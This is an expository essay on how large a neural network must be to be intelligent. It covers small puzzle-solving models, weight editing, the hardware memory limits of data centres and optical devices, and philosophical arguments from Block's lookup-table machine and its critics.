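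### Puzzles with seven million parameters

The ARC-AGI puzzles are suitable for testing very small networks because solving them requires almost no factual knowledge. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. It works with the puzzle, its current answer, and a scratchpad of numbers that have no fixed meaning. The network updates the scratchpad six times and then revises the answer. It runs these seven steps three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, so a signal can pass through 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers, counting each reuse of the two.

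| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, its predecessor | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with a custom program around it | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The network did better than R1 with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. Adding parameters lowered its score on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, where a version with four layers and fewer repetitions solved 79.5%, against 87.4% for the two-layer version. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to the small training set of 1,000 puzzles, which a larger network can memorise instead of learning to solve.

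The model is highly specialised, however. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the design that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. R1 can attempt the same puzzles without special training, and can also write an essay or a program. But building the small model did not require a large one, and training it on the ARC puzzles took about three days on four data-centre processors.

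The figure of 7 million also excludes the numbers learned for individual puzzles. Training used about 1,000 altered copies of every puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid turned, and each copy had its own learned list of 512 numbers. For the 960 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 experiment, these lists add up to as many as 490 million numbers, about 70 times as many as the network contains. They include lists for the test puzzles, whose example pairs were part of the training data. The system has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle.

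*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, August 2026) describes a network from the company Pathway, with 150 million parameters, that avoids this. It reads the examples of an unfamiliar puzzle one after another, stores what it finds in a working memory, and revises its internal state many times before answering, all without changing its parameters. It solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each. The best general models were far ahead by then. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* puts Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 97% to 98%, though at nearly a thousand times the cost per puzzle.

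Engdahl and colleagues also tested how well the network could apply a rule beyond the examples it had seen. In one task, it had to sort bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with five bars, but got 29 of 36 outputs right with six, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. A single example with eight bars raised the eight-bar score to about half. The network did much better on simpler rules, such as replacing each colour with another, where it made no mistakes in 96 attempts. It can therefore learn some rules from a few examples, but it had not learned a way of sorting that works for any number of bars.

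This model is specialised too, since Pathway trained it only on puzzles in the ARC style. Large models contributed indirectly, because one of its training collections, ARC-Heavy, consists of puzzles that researchers produced with the help of OpenAI's language models. Pathway keeps the design details secret, and the tested system includes other software that constructs and ranks candidate answers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the score is due to the 150 million parameters.

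### Changing a few weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a weak general language model, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the model's parameters, or weights, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without any training. Astra changed 131,072 of the 873 million parameters, or about 0.015%. This raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

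The original model often got stuck repeating itself, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Each layer passes on a list of 1,024 numbers, and Astra found that two of the 24 layers added a particular pattern to this list when the model repeated itself. Astra edited 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of these two layers so that the columns added the opposite pattern, five times as strongly. After the edit, only 33% of answers reached the limit.

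The sixfold rise in the score overstates the gain in ability. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and did not teach the model any mathematics. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Syed found that the unedited Qwen model already solved 41% of the problems with its long "thinking" mode switched off.

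The repair also did not require a frontier model. Syed used ordinary training to adjust 140 weights in a few minutes on one processor, and reached 39% within 4,000 tokens, up from 15.4%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, made the same kind of repair with a standard optimisation method, changing an eighth as many weights as Astra did. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model edited its own weights, and one edit to 16 numbers raised its MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 24.2%.

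The choice of weights matters less than the original result suggests. When Syed trained 1,398 randomly chosen weights, the score hardly changed, but training 139,750, about as many as Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. About a third of that gain came from a change equivalent to raising the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random.

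Astra's edit may have done slightly more than stop the loops. In Syed's tests with the full 32,768 tokens, the model scored 52.1% with Astra's edit and at most 46.7% with his own edits. Combining the two, with his own at half strength, raised the score to 62.2%. He chose that strength using the same 500 problems, so the figure is slightly inflated. A general model of this size can therefore do noticeably better than its published version without extra parameters. It is still far below the frontier models, and none of these edits gave it knowledge it lacked.

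Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write whole networks from scratch, which is closer to what McCulloch and Pitts did. Given only the rules and code of a simplified version of the video game Breakout, Astra wrote a network that averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for one that had learned by trial and error for 500 million steps. Astra first worked out a procedure, calculating where the ball would land and moving the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues left out the obvious comparison with the same procedure written as an ordinary program.

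Networks written this way are small because their task has a short description, and each one can do only that task. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) applies the idea to everyday chores, such as repairing a malformed data file. A 4-billion-parameter model converts a description of the chore into a compact add-on for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The smaller model can then do the chore on its own, but a new chore needs another add-on from the larger one.

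## What hardware allows

The largest open-weight models have 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fit in the memory of six current accelerators, the processors that data centres use for neural networks. A big data centre has tens of thousands of accelerators or more, so companies could store far larger models than they run today. Running a larger model is harder than storing it, because the hardware also has to move the parameters from memory to the circuits that use them.

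### Transistors, chips and data centres

According to Wccftech, NVIDIA's 2026 accelerator, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, and the memory attached to it has another 2.5 trillion. AMD lists 320 billion for the competing MI455X. Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into separate chips. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* reports four trillion transistors for the newest one.

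The computers of 1948 had about 10^4 switching units, so one Rubin has some 30 million times as many, not counting its memory. Culbertson thought many billions of cells would never be available. Each of his cells with 300 inputs would take over a thousand transistors, so one Rubin could provide only about 300 million of them, while a rack of 72 could provide about 20 billion.

NVIDIA states that a data centre with 100 megawatts of power can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which have 12 petabytes of memory between them. Including the memory, they contain about 10^17 transistors, roughly a thousand for every synapse in a human brain.

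The largest sites are about ten times as big. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, can draw 1,037 megawatts. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

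SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity of any single site, which Epoch AI rates as equal to 1.1 million H100s. An H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so Colossus 2 could in theory perform about 10^21. That is a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain, and he was about 90% confident that it would be enough. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

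### Trading number for speed

Yudkowsky points out that one fast unit can do the work of many slow ones in turn. If each of von Neumann's 10^10 neurons acts 100 times a second, together they produce 10^12 events a second. A unit that acts 10^9 times a second can do the work of ten million neurons, so a thousand such units can do the work of all of them. Current accelerators run at more than twice that unit's rate.

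This assumes that a unit can process all of a neuron's inputs at once. With 10^14 connections, each neuron has about 10,000 inputs. If the machine instead handles them one by one, with a multiplication and an addition for each, 100 times a second, the total is 10^14 × 100 × 2 = 2 × 10^16 operations a second. A single Rubin chip can perform up to 1.75 × 10^16 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so little more than one chip would be enough for the arithmetic.

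Taking turns reduces the number of switches needed but not the storage, because each simulated neuron's connection strengths must be kept while it waits. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, the connection strengths take up 100 terabytes. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the machine needs 348 of them, or five racks. With AMD's MI455X, which has 432 gigabytes, it needs 232. Either way, the machine has hundreds of times more arithmetic capacity than it can use, because its builders have to buy processors to get their memory.

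The chips can read their shares of the strengths simultaneously, so a complete pass takes as long as one chip needs to read its memory. A Rubin reads 288 gigabytes at 19.2 terabytes a second, which takes 15 milliseconds. The MI455X takes 18.5 milliseconds. At 15 milliseconds a pass, the machine completes 67 passes a second, and it would need 521 Rubins to reach the 100 passes a second assumed above. Memory and data movement set the limit, and the number of switches hardly matters.

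### Why memory is the bottleneck

Language models already run into this problem. They produce one token at a time, and *A3C3* (2026) explains that the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token (in a mixture of experts, only the active ones). A Rubin chip can perform about 900 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. A token needs two operations per parameter, so if the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic circuits can be busy only about 0.2% of the time.

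Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The processor reads a parameter once and uses it to compute the next token in several hundred conversations. However, each conversation also has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens. The cache grows with the conversation, and the processor has to read each one separately. A robot that runs a model only for itself also can't spread each parameter read over many conversations.

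Processors' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than the speed at which they read memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2022, NVIDIA's processors rose to 80 times their original speed at 64-bit arithmetic, but to only 17 times their original speed at reading memory. Accelerators usually use HBM, a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, although ordinary memory had been getting cheaper. A fourfold increase in the capacity of memory chips used to take three to six years and now takes more than ten.

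Faster kinds of memory hold less, so a designer can trade speed for capacity. The table gives estimates for 100 terabytes of each kind, based mostly on Ma and Patterson's approximate figures. The power figures are for the memory alone.

| Kind of memory | Units needed | Time for one pass | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash cards | 25 | 17 minutes | 1.2 kW |
| Low-power memory modules | 6,250 | 0.3 seconds | 19 kW |
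| High-bandwidth flash (in development) | 196 | 0.3 seconds | up to 16 kW |
| HBM4 stacks | 2,084 | 29 milliseconds | 83 kW |
| Cerebras wafers, on-chip memory only | 2,273 | 1 microsecond | not given |

The last row uses 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory per wafer, the figure reported in The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Ma and Patterson point out that Cerebras and another company, Groq, had hoped to use only on-chip memory, but language models became too large for it and both had to add external memory.

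Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash for holding parameters, since it would store about ten times as much as HBM at a similar speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but a finished model's parameters don't change. They also suggest placing processors closer to the memory, which can move two to five times as much data per watt. Putting the processor on the memory chip raises that to five to ten times, but software then has to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. They doubt this is practical for large models in data centres.

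Dettmers is therefore right about where the bottleneck is. But a machine with one parameter per synapse would take five racks, and a 100-megawatt data centre could hold more than a hundred such machines.

### Chips with a model wired in

A processor does not have to fetch parameters that are built into its circuits. Taalas, a Toronto company that AMD agreed to buy in August (AMD, 2026), makes chips like this. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), their transistors encode a model's weights and the flow of its data. The first chip, HC1, contains the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It has 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, or between six and seven per parameter.

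Taalas co-founder Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user. He says this is almost ten times as fast as the best alternative, and that the chip uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. The comparison slightly favors the chip because Taalas compressed the parameters to 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges made the model somewhat worse. The second generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

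A chip with one model built into its circuits cannot be loaded with a new model, though small add-ons can adjust the existing one. Taalas needs two months to make a chip for a new model. Building a chip for a single model would have made no sense when each task had its own network, but it is more reasonable now that one general model does many tasks and stays in use for about a year.

These chips save energy and time but not silicon. In an interview with The Next Platform (2026), Bajic said that the next generation could hold 20 billion parameters per chip, and that models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion per chip, though, one trillion parameters would take 50 chips and two trillion would take 100. A model with 10^14 parameters would take 5,000, compared with 348 Rubins.

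### A neural network made of glass

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, propose taking hard-wiring much further by building a device whose natural physical behaviour carries out the whole computation. They point out that a chip like HC1 still has to move the key-value cache and other intermediate results around. They think the devices they propose might reach 10^15 or even 10^18 parameters.

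They give three reasons for wanting models of that size. Developers have always used bigger hardware once they could afford it. The work would also make models of today's size cheaper to run. Finally, the brain has about 10^14 synapses, and its neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones. Human-level intelligence might therefore take 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or 10^21.

The argument from the brain best supports the lowest of these numbers. The network that Spieler and colleagues used to imitate a cortical neuron had fewer than ten parameters per synapse, which would give the whole brain at most about 10^15 parameters. Reaching 10^18 would require 10,000 parameters per synapse. Wright and colleagues say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models, and the mathematical and scientific results of 2026 came from probably far smaller models.

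At one byte each, 10^18 parameters fill an exabyte. The densest flash memory stores about 30 gigabits per square millimetre, so an exabyte covers roughly 250 square metres. If manufacturers could stack the layers without limit, it would fit in a cube a little over 20 centimetres wide. But reading all 8 × 10^18 bits over a link that carries one terabit a second would take 8 million seconds, or about 90 days.

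Wright and colleagues conclude that models of this size are unlikely to be practical on computers that keep memory and processing apart. This is true of a single link between memory and processor, but a data centre has millions of links. One Rubin reads its memory at about 150 terabits a second, and 3.5 million Rubins could hold the exabyte and read all of it in 15 milliseconds. Wright and colleagues' comparison allows for this, since it gives a digital machine of that size 25 milliseconds per pass. No law of physics rules out such a machine, and the main obstacle is its scale. At 2.5 kilowatts for each Rubin, including its share of the rest of the site, it would need 8.7 gigawatts, about eight times what New Carlisle's hardware can draw.

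The device described in most detail is a long tube of glass. Each parameter is a region about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and its value is the region's refractive index, which sets how fast light travels there. A laser sends in a pattern of light that represents the input. As the light travels down the tube, these regions bend it and make it interfere with itself, and detectors at the far end read the resulting pattern as the output.

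With weak light, the tube would act as a single layer that can only multiply its input by a fixed matrix. To get the effect of many layers, Wright and colleagues use pulses intense enough to alter the refractive index. For 10^18 parameters, the pulse reaches 4.5 gigawatts but lasts a trillionth of a second. The table gives their estimates for one run of the model, with ordinary accelerators for comparison.

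| Parameters | Size of the glass | Time, glass | Energy, glass | Energy, accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 millijoules | 1 joule |
| 10^15 | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 microsecond | 1 millijoule | 1 kilojoule |
| 10^18 | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 microseconds | 10 millijoules | 1 megajoule |

Accelerators work through parameters one by one, so a thousand times as many parameters take a thousand times as much energy. The glass uses only ten times as much energy for the same increase, because sending light through the extra glass takes almost no energy, provided little of the light scatters. The energy goes into making the pulse and converting data at the two ends.

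These are rough physics estimates, and Wright and colleagues warn that some of the costs may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The size is also unsettled, because their appendix describes a tube for 10^18 parameters that is half as long and half as wide. At one parameter per cubic micrometre, that smaller tube would hold only about 10^17.

They acknowledge that nobody can yet make glass with so much detail in three dimensions. Nobody knows how well light in glass can perform the computations that language models need, and a single defect might ruin a device. In one version, the equipment at the ends would have to handle 25 petabytes a second, about 200 times the record for an optical link.

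Training may be the hardest part. A designer has to choose all the parameters before making the glass, which means repeatedly simulating the device on a conventional computer. Wright and colleagues expect this to become too expensive somewhere between 10^12 and 10^18 parameters. Each finished device would also differ slightly from the simulation and from other copies. Wright and colleagues suggest using existing devices to help design larger ones, or linking thousands of smaller devices under a digital manager. The first approach is untested, and the second produces a team of smaller models, which may be less capable than one large model.

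This is still a proposal. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that light-based computing is not ready for the largest language models, and that in the near term light will be more useful for carrying data between chips.

### Landauer's limit and the brain's 20 watts

Landauer's principle, the basis of Carlsmith's limit method, follows from counting a memory cell's possible states. A cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two, and resetting it to 0 leaves one. The lost possibility has to show up as disorder somewhere else, which in practice means heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that the heat is at least

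kT ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.69, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Current hardware uses far more energy than this limit requires. At full speed, a Rubin uses about 1.4 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation, some 50 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Moving data takes even more energy. By Ma and Patterson's figures, an HBM4 stack delivers 41 gigabytes a second per watt, or 3 × 10^-12 joules per bit, which is a billion times the minimum. Fetching a one-byte parameter therefore takes almost 90 times as much energy as multiplying by it and adding the result.

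Wright and colleagues mention that some physical networks might get round the limit, which applies only to erasing.

The 348 Rubins that hold 10^14 parameters would draw about 870 kilowatts, more than 40,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Most of this gap comes from unused arithmetic capacity, since the chips could together perform about 6,000 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain does not need separate parts for memory and arithmetic. At full speed, a Rubin performs 7 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, only about seven times fewer than the brain's 5 × 10^13 under the same estimate. Across Carlsmith's full mechanistic range, the Rubin could be anywhere from 14 times more efficient than the brain to 700 times less.

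### What fits in a robot or a phone

A data centre can use as many racks as its power supply allows, but a robot has to carry its hardware and battery. Space is the smaller problem, because at the density Wright and colleagues give for flash, 100 terabytes would take up about 1.3 cubic centimetres of bare silicon, which would fit in a phone.

Reading 100 terabytes of memory takes too long to be practical. A 16-gigabyte module of low-power memory, the kind phones use, draws 3 watts and delivers 51 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one pass through the 100 terabytes takes 33 minutes. A model like Karpathy's cognitive core, with a billion parameters of one byte each, could produce about 50 tokens a second from the same module.

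A robot could save power by reading only the connections that are active, as the brain in effect does. It would read 10^13 to 10^14 bytes a second, based on Byrnes's count of the brain's pulses. HBM4 memory would need 240 to 2,400 watts for these reads alone. That is 12 to 120 times what the whole brain uses, and it would quickly drain a battery small enough to carry.

Wright and colleagues hope that physical networks will run in robots and other portable devices, but they think the lasers and detectors would probably make the optical version too bulky. An electronic version might be small enough, but they could not estimate its performance with any confidence.

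Landauer's limit would allow a phone using 3 watts to erase 10^21 bits a second, or a million for each of the 10^15 operations a second in Carlsmith's central estimate. Engineers don't know how to get close to that limit, but they have a great deal of room for improvement.

A robot can also keep most of its hardware in a data centre and communicate with it by radio. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, which is less than the 15 milliseconds needed for one pass through the parameters. The robot would depend on its connection, but it could use a machine as large as a data centre can run.

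If a mind needs much less than one parameter per synapse, the robot may be able to carry all of its parameters on board. Byrnes's revised limit for what an adult has learned corresponds to 200 to 400 billion parameters, which would fit on 10 to 20 of Taalas's second-generation chips.

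## Whether a machine too large to build proves anything

Nobody will ever build Culbertson's robots, but philosophers have argued from machines like them since the year he described them. In their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), Claude Shannon and John McCarthy used the designs of Culbertson and Kleene to object to Turing's imitation game. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) quotes their objection that someone could, in principle, build a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to every input it might receive. The machine would pass Turing's test by looking up each reply in a kind of dictionary, which is not what people normally call thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking has to mention how a machine arrives at its responses.

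### Aunt Bertha in a table

The best-known version of this objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

People could type only finitely many series of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers could go through them all and store in a machine those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers store a single reply to each possible remark, so the conversations form a branching tree.

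The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. He says it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, because it only searches a list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing does not have to be like a human's, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if they thought quite differently.

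Block estimated the machine's size. There are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and he arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. There are then 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations of 100 such sentences. The tree has only about 10^750 branches, because only the judge's 50 remarks multiply the possibilities. The true number is higher, since the machine must also have replies ready for a judge who types nonsense.

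### Four senses of "possible"

Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. He distinguished logical possibility from what the laws of nature allow and from what is feasible. Feasibility depends on technology and money, which gives four senses of "possible", each stricter than the one before. Every example in the table except the last meets the standard in its own row but fails the standard in the next row.

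| Sense of "possible" | Example |
|---|---|
| Without contradiction | Block's table for an hour of conversation |
| Within physical law | a glass network with 10^18 parameters, as far as anyone knows |
| Within present technology | 10^18 parameters on 3.5 million Rubin processors |
| Affordable | 10^14 parameters on 348 Rubin processors |

The last two standards change over time. In 1956 nobody could have built a machine that stored 10^14 bytes, and now such a machine fills five racks. The first two do not change, although physicists may discover they were wrong about the second.

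Block's argument required his machine to be possible only in the weakest sense, but he also suggested that it might be physically possible. He wrote that nothing in physics ruled out infinitely divisible matter, which could store unlimited information in a space the size of a head. He also proposed ways to shrink the table. The judge could be limited to Basic English, which has 850 words, or the machine could combine a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a short program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by responding to key words.

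Using Basic English would not shrink the table enough. Suppose the judge types 1,000 words in all and has on average only four plausible choices for each. That still allows 4^1000 conversations, or about 10^602. Tricks could shrink the table far more, but a machine that relies on them is no longer just a table, and how intelligent it is depends on what the tricks do.

### How long a table could keep talking

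Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and asks how long a physically possible one could talk. He rejects the idea that divisible matter could provide unlimited storage because, according to work on quantum gravity, the surface area of any region limits the information it can hold, whatever the matter inside is made of.

His calculation starts from the information in ordinary speech. English carries about 5 bits per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which makes 16.7 bits a second. Each additional second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A table with N bits of storage runs out after roughly

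(log₂ N) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first ignores the surface limit and allows one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres wide. A store the size of the universe would then hold about 5 × 10^183 bits, enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

A table that large would also be useless, because a signal would take billions of years to return with a reply from its far side. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) therefore requires that a signal be able to reach the edge of the table and return during the test.

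| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The size of the universe, ignoring signal delays | 36.6 seconds |
| Small enough for one round trip during the test | 26.9 seconds |
| The same, with storage limited by surface area | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

These times are slightly too low for a real conversation because the calculation counts both speakers' words. A tree needs only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's words multiply the cases. If the judge does half the talking, the times roughly double. With signal delays included, even the most generous figure is under a minute.

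A machine might also pass by luck, if its programmers happened to store replies to the questions the judge asked. Shieber uses statistics to put a limit on the chance of this. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks k of them at random, the chance that it handles at least three quarters of those is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that does this well can almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations, which is far too many to store.

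However, real judges do not pick questions at random. Many ask similar ones, so a machine with stock replies to popular questions could last longer than these figures suggest. The calculation rules out a complete table, but a judge has to ask unusual questions to expose a partial one.

Shieber concludes that Block's table gives no reason to doubt the intelligence of a machine that has actually passed a long enough test. He does not claim to have shown that every machine that passes is intelligent.

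### What a small book must contain

If a machine is too small to be a table of answers, it must produce them in some other way. Hector Levesque examines how in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), which criticises the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines answering messages in Chinese, which he does not know, by following a book of instructions. He says he could memorise the whole book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book, and he replaces Chinese with something easier to analyse.

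In Levesque's Summation Room, each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person inside, who cannot add, must return the total. The person looks it up in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty levels. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the last leads to an entry with the total, so the person never adds anything. But Book A has 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^100. He considered 10^20 entries the limit of what people could build, and a partial version of that size would contain a randomly chosen list with a probability of 10^-180.

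Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, along with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. The reader gets the right total by looking up sums in the table 600 times. Levesque says that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 sums. The reader uses the device to add the numbers on the list one at a time and keeps track of the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too, because it is ordinary addition in a number system with ten billion different digits instead of ten. So a person can use a large table and still really be adding. If the table is too small for the whole task, the reader has to split the problem into parts and combine the results.

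The same reasoning applies well beyond arithmetic. By Shannon's count, almost no functions have small circuits, so a small machine that gets a huge number of cases right must be using some pattern in the task. Which pattern it uses cannot be inferred from its size. This hardly matters for sums, since people would call almost any method addition if it worked for every list, but it matters a great deal for conversation, because nobody knows which patterns are enough. Levesque admits that "we can only wave our hands" about Chinese, but he thinks Searle now has to explain why conversation should be easier to fake than sums.

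The machine must also be right in nearly every case. One that gets 95% of sums right might be using shortcuts that fail when there are many carries. Such shortcuts are harder to rule out in conversation, because judges forgive mistakes and people make them too.

Trained networks provide some direct evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. It had enough room to keep them, but a training rule that penalised large parameters favoured the general method. A shortage of space is therefore not the only thing that can lead a network to a general method.

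Shieber's formula also shows that a large language model cannot be a complete table of conversations. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters store 3.6 × 10^12 bits, enough for a table covering only 2.5 seconds of conversation, or about eight words.

The model could still have memorised answers to common questions. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), therefore start by assuming that language models are like Block's machine and look for evidence against it. In the second part of their review, they conclude, with some qualifications, that these models do more than approximate a lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes only that they do not always rely on one.

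### Where the table would come from

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table would be as stupid as Block says, and asks where its entries would come from. He rules out having people act out every conversation, because that would bring in their intelligence. He supposes instead that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind.

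Programmers often make software faster by calculating results in advance and storing them. Taken to its limit, this technique turns the mind program into Block's table. Each entry would also need a list of delays, so that Aunt Bertha takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott argues that if the original program had a mind, we should say the optimised version has one too, since the main difference is that it has a shorter life. He thinks people find the table stupid because they look at the simple search routine and ignore everything stored in the table.

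His argument makes Block's verdict less certain, but I don't think

 it overturns it. Calculating results in advance preserves the answers but not the work that produced them. Someone who fills in Book A by adding has added, while someone who later reads the total off the page has not. Block could likewise say that all the thinking took place while the program was filling the table.

A table is therefore no shortcut to a machine that talks like a person. Unless the entries are right by chance, something that can already hold a conversation has to go through some 10^750 conversations to produce them.

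### Polynomial and exponential size

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that some differences in quantity are so large that they amount to differences in kind. One example he gives is reading a 400-page book versus reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theorists draw a similar line between resource requirements that grow as a fixed power of a problem's size (polynomial) and those that grow exponentially.

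Aaronson uses the lookup table to defend the possibility of AI. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that computers cannot reproduce human mathematical understanding, because of limits on what is computable at all. Aaronson assumes that 10^20 bits are enough to record any conversation in which one person decides that another is conscious. A table of all such conversations would be far too large to fit in the universe, but it would be finite, so a computer could in principle produce the right replies. Anyone who says that no computer could pass the Turing test must therefore argue that passing takes too much time, memory or program code.

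Penrose could have claimed that every program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it, since mathematicians cannot even prove that P and NP are different. He also reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. Van Rooij and colleagues later tried to prove a similar claim.

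Aaronson is more cautious about using size to judge whether a program has a mind. Many of Searle's critics say that a lookup table would understand nothing, but that a compact program with the same replies would need concepts and an ability to reason. On this view, only the compact program has a mind, because of how the two programs' sizes grow. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but declines to endorse it.

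He has good reasons to be cautious. "Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how quickly a method's need for computing resources grows as conversations get longer. Human conversations have limited length, and within that limit an exponential method can need fewer resources than a polynomial one. Block points out that the brain may use methods whose needs grow exponentially but stay manageable for a lifetime. A definition of intelligence that ruled out all such methods might therefore exclude people.

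Block also doubts that compactness is enough for intelligence. A computer could imitate someone by calculating the motion of every particle in their body, and the amount of computation would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He suggested that this machine arguably would not be intelligent either. He extended the suggestion to machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychological mechanisms, but later told Shieber that this extension went too far. Compactness is better treated as evidence about how a machine works than as part of what intelligence is.

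### Which claims depend on size

In a 2010 online discussion, Block agreed that his machine is impossible to build and said that this is fine because "the point is a conceptual one". He is right about the claim he was attacking, that intelligence simply is the capacity for sensible conversation. That claim has to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it. A defender can still dispute Block's verdict on the machine, as McDermott does, but cannot answer him by pointing to its size.

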